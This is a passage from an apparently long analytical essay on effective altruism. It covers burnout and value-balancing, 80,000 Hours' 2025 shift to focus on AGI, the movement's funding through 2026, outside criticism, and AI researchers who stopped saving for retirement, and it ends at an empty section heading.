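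Soares also tells readers to do as much as they can over a long period, and compares programmers who work late every night to people who start a marathon at a sprint. His example of a true moral commitment is Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children to safety during the Holocaust, survived torture and then went back to the work. Soares admits he has no idea what she felt, but he imagines she saw going back as an honour. A person can therefore follow his advice and still give up nearly everything, if that is what they most want to do.

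### Strohl's model of burnout

People can be wrong about what they want. In *My Model Of EA Burnout*, Strohl (2023) argues that when effective altruists burn out, it is usually because they have spent years serving the values they think they should have and neglecting the ones they actually have. Strohl defines values as drives to action, which move a person to choose one option over another. For example, someone who stays in to watch a film instead of running errands in cold rain is acting on a value of comfort.

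The model describes an imagined person, based partly on Strohl's experience, who starts with eleven values. One day this person learns that nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might kill everyone, perhaps soon. The danger directly threatens two of the values, the wellbeing of others and personal longevity, and the person is more frightened than ever. They then reason that the other nine are also at stake, since nobody can enjoy beauty or comfort if the species is gone. They conclude that they need a new strategy for life.

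The new list comes partly from two of the person's old values. They value accuracy, so they follow the argument, and they value social harmony, so they fit in with the people they now spend time with, who are thinking about the same risks. They come to believe that they should hold seven values.

| Values the person started with | Counterpart on the new list |
|---|---|
| Wellbeing of others | Wellbeing of others |
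| Personal longevity | Personal longevity |
| Power | Impact |
| Social harmony | Collaboration |
| Accuracy | Empiricism |
| Abundance, novelty, beauty, growth, comfort, excitement | None named |

The new list also includes openness and calibration, meaning confidence that matches the evidence. Strohl warns that even the paired values may not connect. A person who enjoys power may get none of that enjoyment from a spreadsheet that estimates their impact.

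Over a couple of years the person changes career, friends and hobbies to suit the new list. They give up designing computer games because it takes a lot of time and doesn't save the world, although the work had satisfied their taste for novelty, beauty, growth and excitement. Most of the desires that used to motivate them now go unmet. Gradually they find it harder to do anything, even alone with a free day. They panic at the thought of work, feel exhausted all the time and can't care about excellent opportunities. Strohl thinks recovery takes years, perhaps a decade.

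On this account, the person was mistaken about their own motives, not about the risk. They were right that collaboration would make them more effective, but wrong to believe it motivated them. Strohl thinks people can practise a useful skill that doesn't motivate them, as long as they know this and choose work that also serves the values they do have. The advice is to build a life in which "the real you can thrive" and to put the excess toward impact. It adds that a reader who thinks they lack the time for fiction or rock climbing "may lack the time not to".

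Alterman's collapse fits this closely, since he gave up music, art and old friends while he was succeeding at his job. But applying the model requires some way to find out what a person values before they burn out. Otherwise the only evidence of whether someone neglected their true values is whether they burned out. One commenter described a possible method, from a book about autism, in which a person recalls five moments when they felt fully alive and looks for what the moments had in common. The commenter had always claimed to value independence, and had even learned to butcher a deer, but found that independence wasn't obviously central to any of the five.

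### Responsibility, power and base rates

A commenter who broadly agreed with Strohl offered the first rival explanation, and thought that burnout often comes from a mismatch between responsibility and power. The more responsible people feel for an outcome, the more power they need to change it, or their efforts will seem pointless. The commenter had noticed this in medicine, crisis work and ordinary offices. Effective altruists are especially exposed because they choose enormous problems and often adopt Yudkowsky's idea of heroic responsibility.

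The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose an AI policy researcher loves the work, paints at weekends and has watched every bill they supported fail. Under Strohl's model, this person should be fine, while the commenter would expect them to struggle if they feel responsible for the result. The remedies differ too, because more painting won't help someone who blames themselves for the fate of the world. That person needs either more influence or a narrower view of what they are responsible for.

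The commenter is nevertheless "a huge proponent" of heroic responsibility, because some problems will go unsolved unless a few people devote much of their lives to them. But the commenter warned that people should not take on such responsibility for things they only feel pressured to value, and that they need to have accepted failure as part of life first. The commenter added that most historical heroes did not have happy endings, and that many more people tried and achieved nothing, so nobody has heard of them. Strohl agreed that something like this was probably part of the explanation, and added a note to the essay saying that the model was incomplete.

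A third commenter blamed burnout on class background rather than introspection or responsibility. He said that in the professional class many effective altruists come from, people expect work to define a person's life. When he told colleagues at a software company that he would probably quit after his paternity leave and live on savings, they didn't believe him. He predicted that effective altruists from other backgrounds would hardly burn out at all. Another reader, who had attended prestigious American universities, replied that nobody there had encouraged students to make solving the world's problems the main purpose of their lives.

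All three explanations assume that effective altruists burn out unusually often. Two commenters asked for evidence. One asked what general research on burnout has found and whether burnout in EA is any different. The other had often heard social workers complain of burnout, and suggested comparing rates across fields to separate the effects of neglected values, heroic responsibility, discouraging work and long hours.

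The only answer was anecdotal. Someone had discussed burnout with about twenty effective altruists over five years, most of them senior. Many said it had wrecked at least a year of their lives, and all the rest were close to someone it had happened to. Such second-hand reports could be common in any profession. If one in ten people in an ordinary profession burns out badly at some point, and everyone knows thirty colleagues, about 96% will know at least one case. The many first-hand reports are better evidence, but people who agree to talk about burnout are more likely to have had it.

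### What newcomers hear

Some critics think the problem starts before people take jobs. One forum member with a background in mental health argued that EA's handbook, introductory reading groups and best-known books give newcomers the impression that they ought to maximise the good they do. In the writer's own introductory group, students who did not yet have careers felt they had to justify not doing more. The writer suspected that few effective altruists live as maximisers, and wanted the handbook to include respectable examples of people who don't.

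A reply quoted the 2022 EA Survey, in which respondents said, on average, that EA had improved their mental health. Students and newcomers were slightly more likely to say so than others. This counts against the claim that the language harms most newcomers, but it is weak evidence about the newcomers harmed most, because they may leave before anyone surveys them.

A comment under Wise's 2019 essay suggests why the problem could persist even though experienced members reject maximising as a way of life. The commenter had for years regarded her view as common wisdom among long-standing members. But in a growing movement, most people at any gathering are new and mainly hear from one another, so each group of newcomers has to learn the lesson again.

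Another of Wise's readers thought essays like hers were part of the problem. He argued that most advice about moral anxiety is written by people who feel it, and that readers learn from it to expect distress from ordinary self-denial. When he decides he shouldn't buy a mocha, he just doesn't buy it. People like him don't need the advice to relax, and if they follow it, a charity may get less money.

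### Valuism

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, turned the advice into a general philosophy that he calls valuism. A valuist works out what they value for its own sake and then uses effective methods to create more of it. He completed five essays on the subject in July 2023, as he announced in *Valuism* (2023).

Greenberg and Ace (2023) apply this advice to effective altruists who say that only happiness and suffering matter, and that everyone's happiness and suffering matter equally. They doubt that any human brain works this way. They ask whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. The trade prevents 1.01 cases of suffering on average and allows one, so a strict utilitarian should accept it. Greenberg and Ace also think that people who deny their other values risk severe burnout,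 citing Alterman and Strohl.

They also argue that it is usually incoherent to deny objective moral truth and still insist that one should care only about total happiness. A reader trained in moral philosophy replied that philosophers have many good answers to this, although he thought some utilitarians of this kind were mistaken. Greenberg answered that he was describing what effective altruists had told him, and that few of them used the philosophers' arguments.

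He restated the view with more emphasis on balance in a June 2026 interview with Rodriguez (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. When two values conflict, he suggests varying the details of the case until the balance becomes clear, then choosing deliberately without pretending that the losing value never mattered. Someone torn between a deadline and a sister's wedding might ask what they would do if the deadline were less important, or if the wedding were a cousin's.

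A commenter under *Valuism* complained that valuism looked like utilitarianism with a different list of things to maximise. The complaint has some force, because a valuist who just adds up points will give every free hour to whichever value scores slightly higher. One of Strohl's readers quoted a passage of fiction about a being that prefers apples to oranges by 1% and, offered a million choices, takes a million apples. It says the selfish and unselfish parts of a person aren't like this. To balance their values, a valuist has to either say that each value matters less once they have served it for a while, or refuse to add the values up. The first answer works for friendship, since a tenth evening in a row with friends adds little, but it works less well for saving lives, because the thousandth child has as much to lose as the first.

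### If the stakes are that high

The mocha drinker also made the main objection to Wise. He said the real question was whether people should have any final goals besides the good of everyone, and he thought they should not. He considered cost-effectiveness a side issue. He thought utilitarianism was the best-supported account of moral truths, if there are any, and if there are none, he still saw no reason to care more about Wise's family than about anyone else's. He made an exception for whatever is a key part of a healthy personal life, but not for gifts to a local arts organisation. Another commenter, who had felt the same conflict, said there is always a convincing reason to spend the next hour on a limitless goal such as ending suffering, so a person can keep other goals only by explaining how they serve it.

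One reply is that a person's other goals do serve the main one. Greenberg points out in the 80,000 Hours transcript that Olympic athletes rest even if they care only about winning. Strohl makes a similar point in the remark about not having time not to climb. Wise gave a different reply in 2019, saying that pancakes with her children matter to her whether or not they make her a better altruist.

The two replies lead to the same advice as long as time off for pancakes makes people more productive. Suppose a researcher's career would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, and that working on Sunday mornings would raise her lifetime output by 5% without wearing her out. Spending those mornings with her children would then mean 400 fewer lives saved in expectation. Someone who values that time only because it helps her work must tell her to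 give it up. She can keep it if it also matters in itself, but anyone who advises this has to accept the loss or show that the estimate is too weak to rely on.

Those extra hours lower the chance that her own children die in the catastrophe by one in twenty million, and few parents would give up every Sunday for that. So it doesn't help much to argue, as Strohl's imagined person did, that no value can survive the end of the world. The case for working rests almost entirely on the eight billion other people.

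The objection also depends on other goals having some weight to begin with, which a strict maximiser can't accept. If high stakes reduce that weight, the question is how much of those goals to give up for how much good. The size of the stakes is irrelevant to the maximiser, who would have to give up her Sunday mornings even if the extra work saved one life, unless she could do more good some other way. Wise's view can account for the stakes, since a person with several goals can put more into one of them when it becomes urgent. But she should base that decision on the difference her own work makes, which may be small even when the danger is enormous.

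The productivity reply is popular because it doesn't require anyone to give up anything they value, but it depends on facts that vary between people. Greenberg admits that harsh self-criticism often works for high achievers, although he thinks it does tremendous psychological harm and may fail in the long run. The athletes he cites rest, but many of them also give up parties, friendships and much of their youth, so the comparison is better support for recovery than for a full life. If the next two years are decisive, a person may be able to work through them and collapse afterwards. Anyone who relies on this reply has to keep asking whether they are an exception, and ambitious people will often think they are.

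A maximiser can still use Wise's budget, because checking once a year is less tiring than checking every evening. But they would keep only the smallest share that leaves them able to work, while Wise also asks how much of her life she wants for her family.

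## 80,000 Hours and the movement's turn to AI, 2025 to 2026

An organisation has no personal life, so it can give all its time to one cause without the losses that Wise and Strohl worried about. It can also steer thousands of other people. The careers service 80,000 Hours is the clearest example, because many effective altruists discovered the movement through its website, podcast and advisers. On 20 March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, told readers of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that the staff would concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of AGI. Many of those who objected to *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) agreed that AI was extremely important, and some worked on it themselves.

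### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours (2025) had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but some of its programmes had worked on it much more than others. The staff now thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, which was "far from guaranteed" but much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They wanted to influence the technology before governments and companies settled the laws and norms around it. They also thought few people were working on the risks, and that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AI.

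80,000 Hours stopped writing new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI and planned "little to no" research into other careers. It also cut back its work on building the EA community. Its old articles on subjects such as factory farming stayed online, though it warned that it might promote them less. It kept listing jobs in other causes on its job board but became more selective about them. Listing a job takes little time, whereas an article about another cause takes up the time of a writer who could be covering AI. The advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so the change was larger for the podcast, which had covered a wide range of topics. About 80% of new podcasts and other content would concern AGI, according to the post *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*. The newcomer who wrote it thought the decision might be justified but disliked the lack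 of consultation.

80,000 Hours would still consider other causes if they affected how the arrival of AGI went. Staff were to ask how much work would "help make AI go better". This could include biosecurity, since AI might help people make dangerous pathogens. 80,000 Hours also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. It referred readers to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, two smaller careers services, and hoped that others would start new ones.

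The staff called 80,000 Hours "cause-impartial". A cause-impartial adviser recommends whatever they think does the most good, and need not give each cause equal time. Some readers still found the term odd for an organisation that had just picked a cause. The critics mostly wanted an adviser who would instead help people compare causes before they had settled on one.

### Objections on the EA Forum

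One of the first people to object in the 80,000 Hours thread, who worked on AI full-time, thought there was too much uncertainty for a central EA organisation to commit to one cause. He pointed out that shorter timelines show that AGI may come sooner, but not that it is more likely to kill everyone. He also worried about losing people, because about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have joined if the movement had ignored their preferred cause. In an earlier *EA Survey*, 31.5% of respondents thought they probably wouldn't have joined in that case, and 57.2% thought they probably would have.

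He also argued that AI is the top priority only for people who give great weight to future generations. Others replied that people who reject longtermism still want to stay alive. One of them suggested that campaigning for a pause in AI development might buy humanity an extra year for a few billion dollars, or about $1 per year of life. This assumes that the campaign works and that everyone would otherwise have died. If the campaign has a one in ten chance of working, and humanity would otherwise have a one in ten chance of dying out that year, the price rises to $100. That is about the most that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, was prepared to pay for a year of healthy life in 2026, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The dispute therefore depended on a familiar unknown, how much a given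 sum reduces the risk.

The EA group at the University of Chicago used to tell students who finished its introductory course to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. Its organisers were already uncomfortable with this, because they presented the advice as covering every cause while knowing it leaned towards AI. After the announcement, one of them expected to send students elsewhere. Another commenter said it would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch" to refer a student to advisers whose advice could lead to only one conclusion. Others thought advisers with strong views should state them openly rather than appear neutral.

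One commenter was excited about the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under a new name and keep a smaller version of the old service. The commenter argued that the audience and trust had taken thirteen years to build and that smaller projects could not replace them quickly. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the main question was what to do with its existing staff and website. The staff member said the existing website did not reflect how urgent the team thought AI was.

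The tone of the announcement also upset people. A commenter who was committed to the movement's other causes found it cheerful and "tone deaf", because it hardly acknowledged that people working on poverty or animals would feel pushed aside. Bowerman apologised for the hurt. He had come to EA through global health and said he was grateful to people who worked on it. Much of the dispute was about feelings, which an apology could settle without a change of strategy. The commenter thanked Bowerman but still thought that 80,000 Hours had understated what it would lose, since it brought so many people into the movement. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, agreed that the loss was real but thought it was worth it.

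The chief of staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, wrote that CEA would continue to promote the movement's principles rather than any one cause, and would help fill the gaps that 80,000 Hours left by turning to AI.

### Cause ratings and money

In the 2024 EA Survey, taken shortly before the decision, about 1,800 to 1,900 people rated each cause on a scale from no resources to top priority. AI risk and global health tied for first. About 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority, while 35% rated AI a top priority and 30% gave global health that rating. Global health had been clearly ahead in the first survey, in 2015. Only AI and animal welfare had risen in the ratings since 2022.

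Survey respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave about 37% to causes that help people in the near term, 35% to long-term causes, including global catastrophic risks, and 24% to animals. Highly engaged members gave 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. People may be persuaded as they learn more or pick up the views of new friends, or those who care about AI may stay longer, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations. Even highly engaged members, on average, gave most of the resources to causes other than long-term ones.

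Coefficient Giving is the movement's largest funder, and its spending on AI has grown much faster than opinion has shifted. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year, and it had committed $352 million in August alone, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its biosecurity funding grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). AI's share of that total therefore rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to roughly a third in 2025.

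In July 2026, however, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective programmes in global health and poverty. It directed $418 million from all its donors in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The largest grant in Coefficient Giving's history, $276 million co-funded with GiveWell, went to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million. It also launched a $165 million fund in September to help poorer countries cope with cuts in foreign aid, and said its giving to farm animal welfare was growing significantly.

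The $1 billion for GiveWell is a "one-off surge". Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the foundation expects other donors to give much more in the coming years, and wants charities to be large enough by then to use the money. That depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". The post does not name them, but the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a wave of new philanthropy. If AI companies' valuations collapse, the malaria charities that expanded in 2026 may be left without the donors they were preparing for.

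Short timelines even gave Coefficient Giving a reason to spend more on global health now. If AI makes the world far richer, poor countries may need less charity later, so a fixed health budget does more good if spent now. This was a secondary reason for the surge, and according to the post, Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health programme, have different timelines. Still, it shows that someone can take transformative AI very seriously and conclude that they should fund more bed nets now.

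Some members thought the surge was a mistake. Dalva argued on the forum that over ten years money would do far more good in AI, biosecurity, American democracy and several other areas. In the same discussion, someone replied that Coefficient Giving had much more than the billion to give away, so it had not necessarily come out of the budget for anything else.

### Three views from inside the movement

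The writer Matt Reardon responded to the 80,000 Hours decision with *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (2025). He read the decision as an announcement that the time for comparing causes was over. He saw the same attitude at a retreat of a former EA group, which he describes in lightly fictionalised form. Three or four of the 25 people there were vegetarian, where he would once have expected about 70%, and after a talk about earning money to give away, the audience asked the questions that strangers usually ask.

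Reardon mainly feared that people would forget why they had begun to care about AI, rather than that they cared too much about it. AI safety organisations avoid moral language so that they can recruit talented people and gain influence, which they plan to use against existential risk later. Reardon compares them to a politician who starts as an idealist and compromises until only the career is left. He writes that the summary reading for one widely used introductory course covered discrimination, copyright and car accidents before what he considered the real risks. More than once he met people who had finished the course and seemed never to have heard of existential risk.

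Reardon's remedy is for people in AI safety to confront factory farming from time to time and explain why their own project matters more. This is useful because the suffering of farm animals is certain and happening now, so a vague account of how a project helps will look weak in comparison. It would also protect against absorption, since people who have to make the comparison can't ignore the other cause. Reardon doesn't think most of the compromises so far have been foolish, and he admits to the opposite fault of caring more about EA as an idea than about its results.

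Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, agreed there were some worrying signs and wanted more research comparing causes. She had also met AI safety researchers who questioned whether their field's usual priorities were best for the world. She thought it would be difficult to stay open to changing course while focusing enough to achieve anything, and that this difficulty was central to EA. One reader of Reardon's essay blamed short timelines, arguing that people who believe there is no time left stop checking assumptions and rely on experts' quick judgements.

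The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), who helped found the movement, makes a different proposal in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wants EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than fade away now that AI safety is a field of its own or return to poverty and animals. Besides preventing AI from seizing power, this includes preventing a small group from using AI to do so, working out whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and protecting public debate from AI propaganda. He suggests that about 15% of members should work on causes outside the movement's traditional ones for now, rising to 30% or more. He also suggests that at least 30% of introductory courses and about half of online discussion should cover these newer subjects or the transition more broadly.

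MacAskill's main argument is that hardly anyone works on the other problems, so one more person could make a large difference. AI safety, by contrast, has training programmes and many applicants, and a new researcher at some companies could earn around $1 million a year including shares. MacAskill admits that few organisations exist to employ people on the other problems, and expects most of those interested to follow other careers until the work is ready for them.

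MacAskill denies wanting everyone to go "all in". He would keep the work on global health and farm animals, and he plans to reassess his own focus after about five years because AI may progress more slowly than he expects. But nearly all the causes he adds matter most if AGI comes fairly soon. Adding them is a hedge against being wrong about which danger from AI is worst, but only the older causes are a hedge against being wrong about AI altogether. He acknowledges that someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely would have the opposite complaint, that he spreads people too thinly.

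A year later, with the movement under political attack, Abi Olvera objected in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that outsiders were confusing EA with its gloomiest members. She describes flying from a diplomatic posting in west Africa to an EA conference in 2017 because she was bewildered by how little people cared about the global poor. She lists what the movement has helped pay for, including health programmes that GiveWell estimates have saved about 340,000 lives, bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides, and the removal of lead from paint. She adds that AI safety is becoming a separate movement whose newer members often have no interest in EA. The people she knows in it work on computer chips, cybersecurity and records of AI failures, and most of this work never attracts attention.

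Olvera says that a loud minority believes AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. She suspects that more of them privately hold a lower estimate and exaggerate it to make people act. The survey and the grants support her claim that the movement is broad, but the line between the minority and everyone else is less clear than she suggests. Geoffrey Irving, a technical researcher of the kind she describes as typical, is on that line with an estimate of about 50%, and Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to an organisation he leads. She bases her suspicion of exaggeration on private conversations, and Coxon reported the reverse about senior people at AI companies.

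### Criticism from outside in autumn 2026

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development in September 2026. Natasha Lennard (2026) replied in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She meant harm from data centres, military uses and the power of billionaires. She was criticising the executives, but people often make the same complaint about effective altruism.

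The complaint that executives benefit from changing the subject may well be true, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. If the complaint is that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms, we would expect people to care less about those harms when they hear more about extinction. Lennard's own examples, mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms in the same weeks as the warnings, suggest that concern about both was rising. Her argument is stronger against a funder with a fixed budget, which has to choose between the two.

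Jacob Davis examined such a budget in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Using a public database of grants, he reported that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million to global health and development. Coefficient Giving reports a total of over $1 billion, so the database may be missing some grants. Even if all the missing money up to $1 billion had gone to health, that would have brought health to only about $310 million, so Davis was right about the balance in 2025. However, those figures predate the extra money for GiveWell.

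He then used EA's own three tests against it. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI safety matters, but denied that it is neglected, citing Anthropic's stock market flotation at around $1.5 trillion. This is a poor measure, because a company's valuation reflects the profits investors expect, not what anyone spends on preventing a catastrophe. He also denied that the work is tractable, since nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe. Partial progress can still be valuable without a complete plan, as the history of cancer research shows, but the lack of one should lower estimates of what a grant will achieve. His third and most serious argument is that much safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so a grant may speed up the danger it was meant to reduce. If it does, neither the size of the danger nor the shortage of funding is a reason to give.

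Davis also thinks the money mainly supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a self-selecting community. Any field that trains its own specialists will look somewhat like this. But the people who judge whether the work is valuable often share friends and employers with those who do it, so funders have reason to seek reviewers from elsewhere. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes the related charge that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Coefficient Giving addressed one small part of this in October, when it promised to pass any shares it gains by investing in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. It will not keep a financial interest in those companies, though many of the donors it hopes for presumably will.

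The Trump administration also attacked the movement. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain that the administration wanted to prevent AI regulation, which it feared would help China and hurt the stock market. The attacks may not have worked, as Nolan and Forlini cite a later poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

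A White House memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). This is a criticism of the breadth of effective altruists' concern, so it is hard to reconcile with the charge that they care only about AI. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, answered that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them, and that equating EA with AI safety would be false. He added that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. By 2025 that was no longer true of Coefficient Giving, and GiveWell's total for the year was only somewhat larger than what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety.

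### Scale, crowding and the cost of being wrong

The pace of AI progress has so far supported 80,000 Hours' turn to AI. Berger spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and policy, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow down, but it did not. By March 2026 he thought continued rapid progress was the most likely outcome, and he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. His colleagues already believed this, which may have influenced him. But he changed his mind slowly and cited measurements as his reason, whereas someone merely following the group would probably have changed their mind faster.

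Rapid progress makes the problem more urgent, but an organisation also has to consider what happens if AGI arrives later than it expects. Suppose that someone who goes into AI safety does 10 units of good if AGI arrives before 2040 and 1 unit if it doesn't, while a career in global health does 3 units either way. AI is the better choice if the chance of AGI before 2040 is above 22%. The staff of 80,000 Hours could therefore be right to concentrate on AI even if they thought AGI would probably arrive after that date. If concentrating on AI does damage when AGI is late, for example because an adviser loses its audience's trust, and the AI career then yields −1 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 36%. If instead the field becomes so crowded that one more person does 5 units of good rather than 10 when AGI arrives early, the threshold rises from 22% to 50%.

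These numbers are invented, but real forecasts fall on both sides of thresholds like these. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives at all, which is close to the first threshold and well below the other two. Members of the AI Futures Project forecast much earlier dates, which would put them above all three.

Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If returns diminish logarithmically and the field's other funding grew as fast, an extra dollar now does about a sixth as much good as in 2024, unless the work has become more urgent or easier. The work may have become both, and Berger reports that better AI models have made practical safety research more tractable. Returns diminish in global health too, where the foundation's plan to spend more led it to accept grants half as cost-effective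 as before.

80,000 Hours influences people's careers rather than their donations, and Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. This supports the 2025 turn to AI, but the shortage is mainly of experienced staff and founders. MATS, a leading training programme for AI safety researchers, takes around 100 people at a time and accepts 4–7% of applicants, which suggests roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications for each intake. A senior engineer may have the experience the field lacks, but a student who hears only about AI may end up competing with many other applicants and never learn that an animal charity would have hired them.

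Mistakes about money are also easier to correct than mistakes about people. A foundation can change its budget within a year, but someone who trained in AI policy at 22 can't easily become a malaria researcher at 30, and a careers service that has lost its general audience may need years to win it back. A forum user, untanglerfish, therefore asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to broadening again if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or AI models failed a stated test by 2030. The announcement had promised only to identify signs that the strategy was failing. Published thresholds would be better, because people who have built their careers on a strategy will find it hard to recognise that it has failed. Koehler accepted that slow AI progress might hurt the organisation's reputation, but thought the world would probably be better off in that case anyway.

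Somebody also has to keep comparing causes, or the movement will not notice when the next person or dollar would do more good elsewhere. MacAskill wrote in 2025 that very few people were still doing this, because most were busy with the problem they had already chosen. Some work continues at the research group Rethink Priorities, which started a fund that divides donations among global health, animals and catastrophic risks. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the fund as the first of its kind. The group's *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* gives its core budget for 2026 as $7.5 million, only part of which pays for comparing causes. The whole budget is less than 0.4% of the roughly $2 billion that Coefficient Giving planned to commit to AI safety and GiveWell's charities that year.

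## Saving, family and career decisions made in expectation of catastrophe

A wrong guess about when AGI will arrive can be harder for a person to recover from than for a foundation. Someone who stops saving for old age at 28, or decides against having children, may not learn for decades whether they were right, and if they were wrong, they can by then repair only part of the damage. Several people who work on AI have explained decisions like these in interviews.

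### What people have said on the record

Nate Soares told the Atlantic's podcast in October 2026, "I do not save for retirement right now." He still had a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, from his time as an engineer at Google, but had paid nothing into it for a decade. The interviewer asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," Soares answered, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He also said he did everything he could to prevent this and did not think it inevitable.

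The headlines went further than Soares did. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, gives the reason as "Because He's So Sure We're All Going to Die", although the same article quotes Soares denying that this is inevitable. Fortune's headline explained the missing contributions by calling him an "AI kills all humans guy". Soares did use those words, but to explain that job losses were not his main worry. A year earlier, in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he had said, "I'm not here saying we're going to die." In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he said that he mourned when he first understood the problem in 2012 and does not lose much sleep over it. He seems nearly certain only that humanity would lose a contest with a superintelligence. He compared it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of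 losing but not of which piece would deliver checkmate.

Soares left Google in 2014, and people can't contribute to a former employer's 401(k), so the idle account is weak evidence of what he believed. The estimate he gave in the interview was for the decade after 2026 and can't by itself explain a choice he made around 2016.

Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28, because he was increasingly worried about AI. He worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, resigned over its approach to safety, and later published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control. In an interview for Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, he told the reporter Rob Price that he had a good deal of money, particularly from shares, and planned to have less of it every year. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) reprinted the article in translation in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*.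 The article also mentions Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement too. He found it hard to imagine leaving money untouched until he was 60, when the world would be so different.

Price's most committed interviewee was a young safety researcher he calls Henry, who saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry had given up dating to concentrate on the work, and he donated a third of his income to AI safety non-profits. He was also planning a shelter against engineered germs that would cost less than $10,000. It would be a positive-pressure grow tent with professional air filters stacked over the intake and three years of food inside. He asked for a pseudonym because he thought people look down on "preppers" and would do so even more if humanity turned out fine.

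Henry's decisions differ greatly in how much he sacrifices. The shelter is an ordinary precaution, and someone certain of extinction would not bother to build one. Giving up dating is much closer to absorption, since it removes a whole part of his life for as long as the work lasts.

Other people in Price's report expected AI to change everything soon and concluded that they needed more money. Some were trying to earn as much as possible before AI made their work worthless. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who distrusts grand predictions about AI, had also increased his savings because of the uncertainty.

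According to *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023), employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, did not pay into their retirement accounts. In a passage from his memoir quoted in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026), Daniel Ellsberg says only that he and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest members of their department, declined RAND's generous plan in their late twenties because they didn't expect to live to collect on it. Ellsberg lived to 92, but that alone doesn't show that he misjudged the odds, because only people in a world that escaped nuclear war can look back on the decision.

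Anecdotes like these don't show how many people have stopped saving. Kokotajlo says he knows many researchers who have. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, the forum user tobyj recalls a party in 2022 at which an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension. This is a later recollection of one man's description of his colleagues, and several commenters replied that they did pay into their pensions. Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on 18 November, and the first two replies argued against stopping.

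### A calculation

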